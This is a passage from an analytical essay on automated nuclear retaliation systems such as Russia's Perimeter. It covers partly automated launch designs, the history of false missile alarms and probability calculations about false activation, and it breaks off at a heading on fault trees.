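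The exercise showed that an order could travel from a radio station to a rocket in flight and then to a silo, and that the missile would fire without its local crew. Nobody disputes that this part was automatic, but the exercise did not show whether a person at the station had to choose to send the order. The 40-minute gap may have been specific to the test, but it is longer than an American land-based missile needed to reach the Soviet Union. With that delay, the system would be too slow for launch on warning, though it could still be used after an attack.

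### How much the crew decided

The main source for the claim that humans control Perimeter is Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that he helped build the system. The journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes a crew that decides whether to launch.

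| Account | What the crew had to do | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Carry out mechanical procedures while devices detected the attack and formed the order | Interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system; American officials confirmed key details |
| Yarynich | Decide whether to launch | His own work on the system, including visits to its bunkers in the early 1980s |
| Hoffman | Decide whether to launch | Interviews, above all with Yarynich |
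| Podvig | Assess the situation before launching, with an unknown degree of freedom | Yarynich's book, other interviews and a 1985 Communist Party document |

Three of these accounts suggest that a human would decide whether to launch, but they are not independent, because Hoffman and Podvig both rely on Yarynich. Blair's sources had also worked on the system. His description and theirs might even fit the same bunker. If an officer turns a key when the instruments show that every condition is met, the officer could call this a decision, while an engineer could call it a mechanical procedure.

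The best evidence against full automation is the 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate in a crisis, according to *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces. He was writing after the 1984 exercise and would hardly have complained if the country already had such a system. The document does not rule out a later change, but Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way.

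Designers had earlier considered an automatic version in which, once leaders activated it, the command rockets would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They abandoned it because the process might have been impossible to stop, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which cites Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces.

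Podvig's statements have shifted somewhat. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) says the command system could already work automatically in the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if the first refers only to the command rockets, or if the automatic mode existed but nobody used it.

He also doubts that the difference matters much at this stage. If the crew must launch when certain conditions are met, an operator who turns a key on seeing a red light does little more than a wire connecting the light to the launch circuit would. He worries more about automation at the start of the sequence, when people assess the warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command.

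Some evidence suggests that Soviet officers did not simply follow signals. Podvig cites a case from Yarynich's book in which the Rocket Forces' command center sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error. But those officers still had a functioning command above them. A crew in a sealed bunker whose instruments showed explosions, and who got no answer from Moscow, would have had much less reason to suspect a mistake.

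### Buying time

Perimeter's builders said it would make leaders less likely to launch too soon. By the mid-1980s, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach parts of the Soviet Union within about ten minutes. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning might have felt compelled to fire before it was too late. Thompson (2009) writes in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that, with Perimeter, the leader could turn on the system and wait. The system would stand down if the warning was a false alarm, such as a flock of geese on the radar, but if the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader died. Yarynich told Thompson that the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake."

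This is the strongest argument that a dead hand can make nuclear war less likely, because it addresses the danger of launching on a false alarm. Suppose leaders consider starting a war by mistake as bad as failing to answer a real attack. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real and *q* the chance that waiting would leave them unable to retaliate. Launching immediately is then the better choice only if *pq* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *q*).

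| Chance that waiting prevents retaliation (*q*) | How sure leaders must be before launching |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

If an alarm looks 70 percent likely to be real, leaders in the first row launch and leaders in the last row wait. But *q* is the leaders' own estimate. If a dead hand would reduce the true probability to 10 percent but leaders believe it is still 50 percent, they launch on the same alarm. The system gives leaders more time only if they trust it during a possible attack, without ever having seen it work in a war.

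The benefit also depends on what the leaders would have done otherwise. If they would have launched on a false alarm, switching on Perimeter instead replaces a certain disaster with a small risk of one. But if they would have waited anyway, switching it on gains them no time and adds the risk that the system fires by mistake.

According to Podvig, Soviet leaders had good reason to wait before retaliating, even without a dead hand. In one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter helped make the existing policy of riding out an attack workable. FAS, by contrast, says that the Soviet command system was based on launch on warning. If so, Soviet leaders kept planning to fire early even after they had Perimeter.

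There is little historical evidence that the Soviet Union trusted the system. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was nearing service, the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way. Its procedures required nuclear explosions to occur before it retaliated, so the change shortened the wait but did not eliminate it.

In January 1995, about ten years after Perimeter entered service, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and the alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. FAS reports that the Russians recognized the mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding on a response. A leader who fully trusted a dead hand should not have faced such a deadline. But if Podvig is right that the briefcases transmit only the preliminary command, Yeltsin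 may have been close to activating the retaliation system rather than launching missiles.

Two years later Defense Minister Igor Rodionov warned Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the control systems. A president who believed him would have had little reason to rely on Perimeter. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine explicitly allowed nuclear use once reliable data showed that ballistic missiles were on their way, and the 2024 version extended this to massive air and space attacks. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain and that the basic procedures have probably not changed. Still, having a dead hand has not led Russia to give up the option of launching on warning.

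The argument does not support the system that Lowther and McGiffin propose, because that system would not wait for nuclear explosions. Buying time also does not require a machine to make the decision, since a leader who trusts a protected crew to retaliate can wait just as calmly.

### A secret deterrent

Perimeter could not deter Americans who had never heard of it, though it could still reassure Soviet leaders. The Soviet military did not even tell Yuli Kvitsinsky, who was the country's lead arms negotiator when the system was created. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes both Kvitsinsky and former CIA director James Woolsey, who replied when Thompson told him about the system, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

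Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, it accepted the risk of an accidental launch without gaining much deterrence in return. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Belyakov had seen the problem in 1985, since his proposal included notifying the adversary when the automatic system was turned on. In an interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that the Americans, by contrast, told the Soviets about their airborne command posts because they wanted to deter an attack.

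Openness might not have reassured Washington, though. Many Americans did not believe the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and Podvig thinks they might also have doubted an explanation of its command procedures.

### Perimeter in 2026

In September 2026, a joint investigation by Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center described a large expansion of Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable between 2018 and 2024. The Insider reports that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometers apart.

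Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but rejects the claim that it "reactivated" Perimeter, because nobody had ever turned it off. According to a poster about the military unit there, construction began in 1982 and work continues to the present. The purchases show the bunker's size but very little about who or what inside it would give a launch order.

Russian officers have been more specific. The Insider summarizes three of their publications:

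- In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on the upgrade, wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty at Object 1335.
- In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.
- In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike."

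Khalin has also written that the upgraded system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian technical usage, an automated system involves a person and an automatic one does not. He was in a position to know what the equipment can do, but his statement does not establish which mode Russia uses. An automatic mode that stays switched off would be consistent with Moscow's official statements about human judgment, but outsiders have no way to check whether it is off.

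Other public statements came mostly from commentators. Vesti (2026), a state news outlet, reported that Alexander Kazakov, a member of Russia's Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, said Perimeter works around the clock and its modernization is a separate matter. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), the government's newspaper, reported the modernization but attributed the finding to the foreign journalists. It also quoted the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Podvig sees no sign of unusual fear, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

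In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok spoke more directly than Dmitry Medvedev had in 2025. He told Vesti that an enemy could not escape retaliation by paralyzing Russia's leaders, because Perimeter would launch the nuclear forces if it lost contact with the leaders after nuclear strikes on Russia. Belyakov wanted to give the United States this kind of warning in 1985, but Khodarenok was speaking as a television expert and not for the government.

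## Designs that automate only part of the decision

In partly automated designs, machines perform some of the steps toward retaliation and a person must perform at least one. Perimeter seems to fit this description, because its sensors and rockets work by themselves but a crew probably still has to act in between. These designs differ so much that readers can't infer much about what a system would do from the label "automated."

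### What a designer has to choose

Retaliation involves detecting an attack, judging what it is, choosing a response, passing authority to someone still alive, and transmitting the order. Machines have long done much of the detecting and transmitting, and the dispute is about whether to automate the steps in between. Lowther and McGiffin cite SAGE, an early American computer network for air defense, as a first step toward artificial intelligence in nuclear command. They add that American leaders were reluctant to hand over "higher-order assessments and launch decisions" to such systems.

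A designer also has to decide whether the system runs all the time or only in a crisis, and whether it acts on a warning or waits for nuclear explosions. According to the National Security Archive, planners for the National Security Council around 1960 doubted that American doctrine would allow a warning system alone to justify launching missiles that nobody could recall. The only source of definitive evidence then on the way was the Bomb Alarm System, which reported nuclear detonations.

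The trigger limits how long the system can wait. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch them. In a thirty-minute attack, that leaves at most 23 minutes to detect the attack, assess it and pause for any second thoughts, whereas a system that relies on submarines can wait for days.

The size of the response is a separate choice, and military planners may push for a larger one. As defense secretary, Harold Brown first supported a launch-under-attack option that used only land-based missiles, but Strategic Air Command convinced him that its war plan also needed the bombers and submarines.

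The most important choice is what the system does when no one answers. A system that needs a person's consent will not launch without an answer, but one that a person can only veto will. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a machine acts while a person watches, from full autonomy, in which it runs unsupervised for a time. A system with a veto becomes fully autonomous when its supervisors die.

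### Five designs

| Design | What the machine does | What a person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advice | Assesses the attack and suggests responses | Orders the launch | No launch |
| Response chosen in advance | Matches the attack to a plan the president approved earlier | Releases the plan | No launch |
| Transfer of authority | Gives launch authority to a surviving commander | Decides whether to launch | No launch |
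| Delayed launch | Starts a countdown and launches when it ends | Can cancel | Launch |
| Full automation in a crisis | Does everything once it is on | Switches it on beforehand | Launch, if it is on |

Of the partly automated designs, those in which a machine advises a human are closest to current practice. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that artificial intelligence and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes him and warns that the speed of such systems could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as launch decisions. If a machine also selects the options a president sees, the president may never learn which ones it left out.

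In the partial version, the response is chosen in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, but a person has to release it. Britain's letters of last resort work similarly, without a computer.

Authority to launch might pass to officers during a nuclear war even without automation. The FAS Public Interest Report's *Command and Control* (1980) predicted that a country whose command system was under attack would let its officers fire at will, "either by prior agreement or last desperate message." An automatic transfer would not depend on anyone surviving long enough to send that message. It would also withhold the power to launch until the system registered an attack and a loss of contact, so a ruler who fears a coup might accept it more readily than ordinary predelegation, which gives officers that power in peacetime.

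James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded North American air defense, made the nearest thing to a real proposal for delayed launch in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Under his "decide under attack" option, a president who was unsure about a warning could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the response would go ahead if a real attack killed the president. Winnefeld stressed that this was not a dead hand, because the president had to order the response first. A fully automatic version would start the countdown without a president's order.

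Oleg Belyakov's 1985 proposal to Soviet leaders is an example of the fifth design, since they would have switched on the automatic system only in a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin describe Perimeter similarly. They think its activation became even less likely once the United States learned of it and signaled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly.

### Garwin and launch under attack

Americans argued about such designs long before modern artificial intelligence. In the late 1970s the Pentagon feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, and it wanted to hide a new missile, the MX, among thousands of shelters. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80 that the United States could solve the problem by launching the Minuteman missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

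The only detailed account of Garwin's reasoning for this policy comes from an opponent. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, reports that Garwin considered the policy a necessary deterrent to a Soviet first strike. None of the land-based missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos, so the United States could not use them to disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack. Garwin admitted that some chance of error would remain despite elaborate safeguards, but he thought the policy was morally better and worth the risk.

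In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987*, Garwin gave a practical reason for not aiming at silos. After striking first, the Soviet Union would have its remaining missiles ready to launch under attack, so they would be gone before American warheads could hit them. Choosing other targets answers William Odom's complaint that the American missiles would only hit empty silos. But Schaefer says the version of the policy that people usually discussed aimed at cities. A force aimed at cities is useless for a disarming first strike, and launching it by mistake would kill far more civilians.

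The Congressional Research Service (1981) set out the wider case for launch on warning. It would cost several billion dollars in better sensors and communications, compared with $40.7 billion for 200 MX missiles in 4,600 shelters. A large, coordinated retaliation would be harder for missile defenses to stop than a piecemeal one. More submarine missiles could stay in reserve, giving Washington something to bargain with when it tried to end the war. Opponents replied that the Soviet Union would attack the warning sensors first. They also feared that it would adopt the same policy, leaving both sides with missiles ready to launch on a false alarm.

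Garwin's plan belongs with the second design because officials would have to make the important choices beforehand. The Congressional Research Service, citing his article, listed these choices, including how much of the force to launch against an attack of a given size and at what targets. In most versions, the president would have had only a yes-or-no decision left. The physicist Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had objected in 1969 to leaving the decision to a "preprogrammed President".

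The Pentagon adopted launch under attack for its silo missiles as what it called an interim measure, but the policy is still in effect about fifty years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*. Although Garwin had confidence in the idea, he called the hazard from Russia's launch-on-warning posture "incalculable" in the Federation of American Scientists' *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, written after the Soviet collapse. He noted that Russia's warning system was weaker than the Soviet one had been.

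### One attack, five responses

Suppose a nuclear explosion destroys Washington during a tense dispute with Russia. No satellite or radar tracked a missile, and nobody can reach the president or any successor. Russia may have fired a stealthy cruise missile, but another state or a terrorist group could also be responsible. American missile silos and submarines are untouched.

If the computer can only advise, it launches nothing when there is no president to advise, though it may calculate a 70 percent chance that Russia carried out the attack. If a cabinet member who can succeed the president is found two days later, the submarines will still be able to retaliate, and investigators may have found evidence in the debris of who was responsible. If every successor is dead and no officer has predelegated authority to launch, the attack may go unanswered.

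If the president approves responses in advance, a surviving officer who cannot identify the attacker has a plan to release only if the president approved one for an attack by an unknown enemy. A plan for responding to a Russian attack would not help, because the officer could not tell whether Russia had attacked.

An automatic transfer system gives launch authority to a general aboard an airborne command post when it detects a nuclear explosion and loses contact with the national leadership. The general can question Moscow, wait for intelligence and keep looking for a successor to the president. The danger is that a successor may be alive but unreachable, such as a secretary of agriculture in Iowa whose telephone isn't working. Once the line is repaired, both the secretary and the general may believe they command the nuclear forces.

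A delayed launch begins a countdown of, say, six hours, during which anyone with the authority to cancel can send the order. If nobody does, the missiles fly to the target planners chose, probably in Russia, whether or not Russia was responsible. Winnefeld's version would do nothing in this scenario because the president died before giving an order.

The crisis-only system launches at once if the president has already switched it on because of the dispute. If the dispute did not seem serious enough to switch it on, the system stays off and the country has no more protection than before.

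Designers could require proof of the attacker's identity before either of the last two systems fired, but an attacker could then escape retaliation by hiding the weapon's origin. Designers could also limit the response to a few warheads, which would reduce the harm from a mistake but also weaken the threat. The transfer of authority handles this scenario best, because the United States loses little by waiting for the decision to reach a living person, who can take the missing evidence into account.

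### The veto and the threat

Each added way for a person to stop the launch gives an attacker more reason to hope that someone will. Schaefer quotes the science writer Nigel Calder, who thought that even a president shown overwhelming evidence of incoming missiles might refuse to act until the warheads exploded. She calls this inhibition human wisdom, but says it would defeat the purpose of launching on warning.

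The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1981 that the United States could launch missiles that were irrevocably armed, armed but possible to disarm in flight, or unarmed until someone armed them in flight. The choice of safeguard would determine what happened if communications failed after the launch. Missiles of the first two kinds would explode on their targets, while the third kind would land without exploding.

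A hypothetical example shows the effect on deterrence. Suppose the machine works 90 percent of the time, and any person able to cancel or approve the launch would choose restraint 80 percent of the time. Let *v* be the chance that such a person survives and can communicate. The chance of retaliation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8*v*) if the launch goes ahead unless the person cancels it, and 0.9 × 0.2*v* if the person must approve it.

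| Chance that someone can be reached (*v*) | Nobody can stop it | A person can cancel | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% | 9% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% | 18% |

The first row applies after a successful decapitation strike, when a power to cancel does not weaken deterrence. In the last row, leaders are alive and in contact, and the two kinds of safeguard give the same result. Even then, the 18 percent chance of retaliation is higher than the 9 percent that deters the attacker in the two-move game.

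Delayed launch therefore keeps most of the benefit against decapitation. It also helps with false alarms, since leaders would presumably be alive and able to cancel during most of them. Winnefeld thought his version could go wrong only if a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of the command system or the president all coincided, and he judged the odds minuscule. They probably are in peacetime, but during a conventional war, an attack on satellites could both produce a false warning and cut the link that carries the cancellation, so the failures would no longer be independent.

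A transfer of authority may preserve nearly as much deterrence. Suppose the transfer system works 90 percent of the time and, when it works, authority reaches a commander 95 percent of the time. If the commander is as reluctant to retaliate as the leaders in the table, the chance of retaliation is about 17 percent. If the commander would launch half the time, it is about 43 percent. Both figures are far below 90 percent but above the 9 percent threshold. For most attackers, ensuring that the decision reaches someone would provide most of the deterrence that a dead hand is meant to provide.

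American policy has relied on this kind of doubt before. President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States would not irrevocably rely on launch on warning, but had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that present policy also creates the uncertainty needed to deter a first strike.

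### Fixed rules and learned judgments

Two of the designs need no machine learning, because a fixed rule can transfer authority or start a countdown after an explosion and a set period of silence. A learned system might determine more accurately whether leaders were really gone, perhaps from unusual patterns in military radio traffic, but its owner could not say in advance exactly what would cause it to report that they were.

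Machine learning is more useful for assessing an attack and matching it to a response. Fixed rules may not cover the destruction of Washington by an unknown enemy, while a learned system would produce an answer anyway. It might name Russia because Russia was the likely attacker in most of its training simulations. If the machine only advised, a skeptical successor could reject that answer, but a fully automatic system would act on it. Horowitz and colleagues also warned in 2019 that such systems can learn in ways their designers did not intend. A president who approved a list of responses would then not know which attack would trigger which response.

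A machine-learning system could also set the length of the countdown to launch, waiting longer when the evidence of an attack was unclear. However, officials trying to cancel the launch would not know how much time they had.

### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could look for such problems before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic, and they examine how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

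Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them, and that human judgment remains central. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. It wants governments to find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including through intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support. A promise to keep a human in the loop addresses few of these uses. If an officer has to rely on a machine's assessment to keep up with events, it is unclear what human control means.

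Reviewers of a delayed-launch system would have to test whether an official could cancel in time with damaged communications. If a system transfers authority, they would have to check that it could not create two commanders at once. If it advises officers, they would have to measure how often officers reject a wrong recommendation in exercises. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find because, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

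## Trigger conditions and the risk of false activation

A system that can launch without human approval needs trigger conditions, which it must detect before it acts. The main candidates are a warning of incoming missiles, nuclear explosions on home territory, and a loss of contact with national leaders. Each can occur when the presumed enemy has not launched a nuclear attack. A launch then would be a false activation, and it would probably start the war that the system was meant to prevent.

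### What can satisfy each condition

Warning satellites detect the heat of rocket motors and compare it with the infrared signatures of earlier launches. After a series of false alarms, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can produce similar signatures. Operators could make the system less sensitive, but then it might miss a real launch.

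Checking satellite data against radar catches many of these errors. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND report on how nuclear war could start by mistake, describes two kinds that this check misses. Some arise in the computers between the sensors and the command posts. Others involve real missiles, which both satellites and radar detect correctly. For example, the United States has considered putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, and Russian sensors might not be able to distinguish these missiles from nuclear-armed ones.

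Waiting for an explosion avoids most of these problems, but meteoroids can also explode with the force of a nuclear weapon. Barrett cites estimates that about eight a year release at least one kiloton of energy somewhere on Earth, and about one a year releases at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990 American satellites flagged one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to establish what it was. If such explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one of at least a kiloton should occur above Russia about every four years, but within 100 kilometers of any given capital only about once in 2,000 years. Many happen too high to shake the ground, and a system that also required ground shock would ignore those.

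A nuclear explosion could also be the work of terrorists or a third country. Sensors can measure light, pressure and radiation, but none of these identifies the attacker.

Silence from the leaders is the weakest evidence, because people in a bunker can't tell whether the leaders are dead or the communication link has failed. Communications are also more likely to fail in a crisis. In one of Barrett's scenarios, heavy traffic and cyberattacks disrupt the channels between Russia's leaders and the Perimeter bunker before any bomb has gone off.

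### The American record in 1979 and 1980

American duty officers responded to signs of a possible launch by holding a "missile display conference", a call among four command posts. If the head of the North American air defense command (NORAD) saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but none had been held as of October 1980.

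Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) says there were about 1,500 to 2,000 display conferences a year in this period, fewer than 100 of them about a potential threat to North America. The senators' exact figures suggest that 1980 was busier than that. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats. In the first half of 1980 alone there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Many of the routine ones had harmless causes, such as operators repositioning a sensor.

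Four events in the two years reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

| Date | Cause | Would raw data from a second kind of sensor have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile | Probably, since satellites would have seen no launch |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system | Yes |
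| March 15, 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles flew in a training exercise | No, because the missiles were real |
| June 3, 1980 | A computer chip failed | Yes |

On June 3 the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

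NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Officers soon concluded that the attack was not real because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. A machine could have made the same checks if its designers had included them, but nobody had foreseen the fault, and NORAD changed the message format only afterward.

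The November 1979 alarm would have been harder to reject as implausible, because the data came from a realistic simulation. According to the National Security Archive, test software had "inexplicably" reached the regular warning display, and early press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were misleading. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, and neither showed an attack. An automated system would therefore need to read the sensors directly as well as NORAD's processed summary.

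Reading the sensors directly would not have helped in March 1980. According to a White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), Soviet submarines launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Designers could program a machine to ignore attacks by fewer than, say, ten missiles, but it would then also ignore a single missile aimed at Washington, the kind of attack that most worries people who fear decapitation.

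### The Soviet record

Soviet warning systems also produced false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing the equipment to a senior party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. It generated a simulated missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. According to Podvig's 2025 review of Soviet and Russian incidents, a command center cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile's path, which had been stored for calibration, as a real attack.

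The best-known case is the satellite alarm of September 1983, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. Podvig thinks writers have exaggerated the danger, because such alarms reached the General Staff fairly often and it could at most have sent the preliminary command. He also doubts that President Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, although Yeltsin said he had.

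Podvig's review is reassuring about the Soviet system as it existed, because the Soviets waited for explosions before retaliating, expected war to come only after a long crisis, and had operators who distrusted their own equipment. Automated launch on warning would remove the wait for explosions, and full automation would also remove the operators' skepticism. An automated system that waited for explosions would keep the most important of the three protections.

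Only one of about thirty Soviet command centers obeyed the mistaken alert order that Yarynich described. Thirty machines running the same program would probably have all responded the same way, so extra copies add little protection against an input that the program handles badly.

### Strict and loose rules

Requiring several conditions at once makes a false activation less likely but also makes the system less likely to respond to a real attack. Suppose each of three conditions is falsely met on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, all three are falsely met on the same day one day in a billion, or about once in 2.7 million years. Suppose also that after a real attack the system registers each condition correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that it registers all three is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent.

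The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that false readings of the three conditions are independent. A terrorist bomb in Moscow could both set off the explosion sensors and cut the link to the leaders. A software fault could make all three conditions appear to be met. If one percent of false readings come from a shared cause that triggers all three conditions, false activation would happen about once every 100,000 days, or 270 years.

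| Rule for launching | Chance of responding to a real attack | False activation if all readings are independent | False activation if 1% share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 90% | Once in 2.7 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| Both of two conditions | 81% | Once in 2,700 years | Once in 250 years |
| All three conditions | 73% | Once in 2.7 million years | Once in 270 years |
| Any two of three conditions | 97% | Once in 900 years | Once in 210 years |

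If false signals share a cause, adding the third condition barely reduces false activations but lowers the chance of responding to a real attack from 81 to 73 percent. Designers would do better to remove shared causes, for example by giving each sensor its own power supply, software and communication line. Requiring any two of the three conditions would let the system tolerate one broken sensor, but the system would also launch if a false missile warning coincided with a failed radio link, even if there had been no explosion.

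O'Brien's doubt about a machine built to tolerate bad data applies here. A machine that waits for better evidence whenever the data are ambiguous may lose the speed it was built to provide.

Governments would not all weigh missed attacks against false alarms in the same way. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms. States with vulnerable forces are the most likely to automate. They also have the most to lose from a missed attack, so they would be tempted to choose the loosest trigger conditions.

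### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. Let *a* be the yearly chance of an attack, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the number of false alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is then approximately *ad*/(*ad* + *f*).

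Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of attack each year, and the system detects 90 percent of attacks.

| How often false alarms happen | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Twice a year | 0.05% |
| Once in 10 years | 0.9% |
| Once in 270 years | 20% |
| Once in 2,000 years | 64% |
| Once in 100,000 years | 99% |

The first row matches the rate of threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. If an attack was as unlikely as the example assumes, only about one in 2,200 of those alarms would have been real. An automated system that launched on that evidence would have been disastrous. Even for the system with three conditions and a shared cause, which activates falsely once in 270 years, only about a fifth of activations would be responses to a real attack.

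Switching the system on only in a crisis improves these odds because an attack is more likely then. If a ten-day crisis carries a 1 percent chance of attack and the daily chance of a false activation is still one in 100,000, an activation is 99 percent likely to be a response to a real attack.

A crisis also makes false activation more likely, because armies move missiles, hackers attack networks, and overloaded communications fail. If the daily chance of false activation rose a hundredfold, to one in 1,000, there would be only a 47 percent chance that an activation during the crisis was a response to a real attack. Nobody knows whether the true increase would be smaller or larger, and peacetime tests could not answer that question.

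### The break-even test

A government could accept some risk of false activation if the system prevented enough attacks. Suppose automation cuts the yearly chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. It then prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a false activation does as much harm as an attack, the system is worth having only if false activations are rarer than once in 2,000 years. The system that activates falsely once in 270 years would cause about seven wars for each one it prevents.

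The threshold depends on the assumptions:

- If the country already has a secure second strike, automation might only cut the chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.099 percent. False activation would then have to be rarer than once in 100,000 years.
- If a dead hand also makes leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm, as Perimeter's builders hoped, that counts in its favor. Preventing one mistaken human launch every 2,000 years would relax the requirement to once in 1,000 years.
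- If a false activation does twice as much harm as the attacks the system deters, perhaps because those attacks would have been limited, the requirement doubles to once in 4,000 years.

Demonstrating that a system meets the threshold is a separate problem from meeting it. If the true rate of false activation is once in 2,000 years, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is about *e* to the power of −*n*/2,000, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 6,000. A government would therefore need some 6,000 years without a false activation to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below the threshold.

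Perimeter has been in service for about forty years with no known false activation. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates higher than about once in 13 years. Even this overstates the evidence, because in peacetime the Soviet equipment could not carry out a launch order.

Running 100 copies of a system for 60 years would not provide 6,000 years of independent testing, because all the copies would share the same design and experience the same world events. Simulations could provide thousands of artificial years, but they would cover only situations that somebody had thought to simulate.

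Even a system that passes the test would not be safe forever. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that if a very low yearly risk never declines, the event becomes nearly certain over enough years. If false activations happen on average once in 2,000 years, the chance of at least one is about 5 percent over a century and 39 percent over a millennium.

### Fault trees

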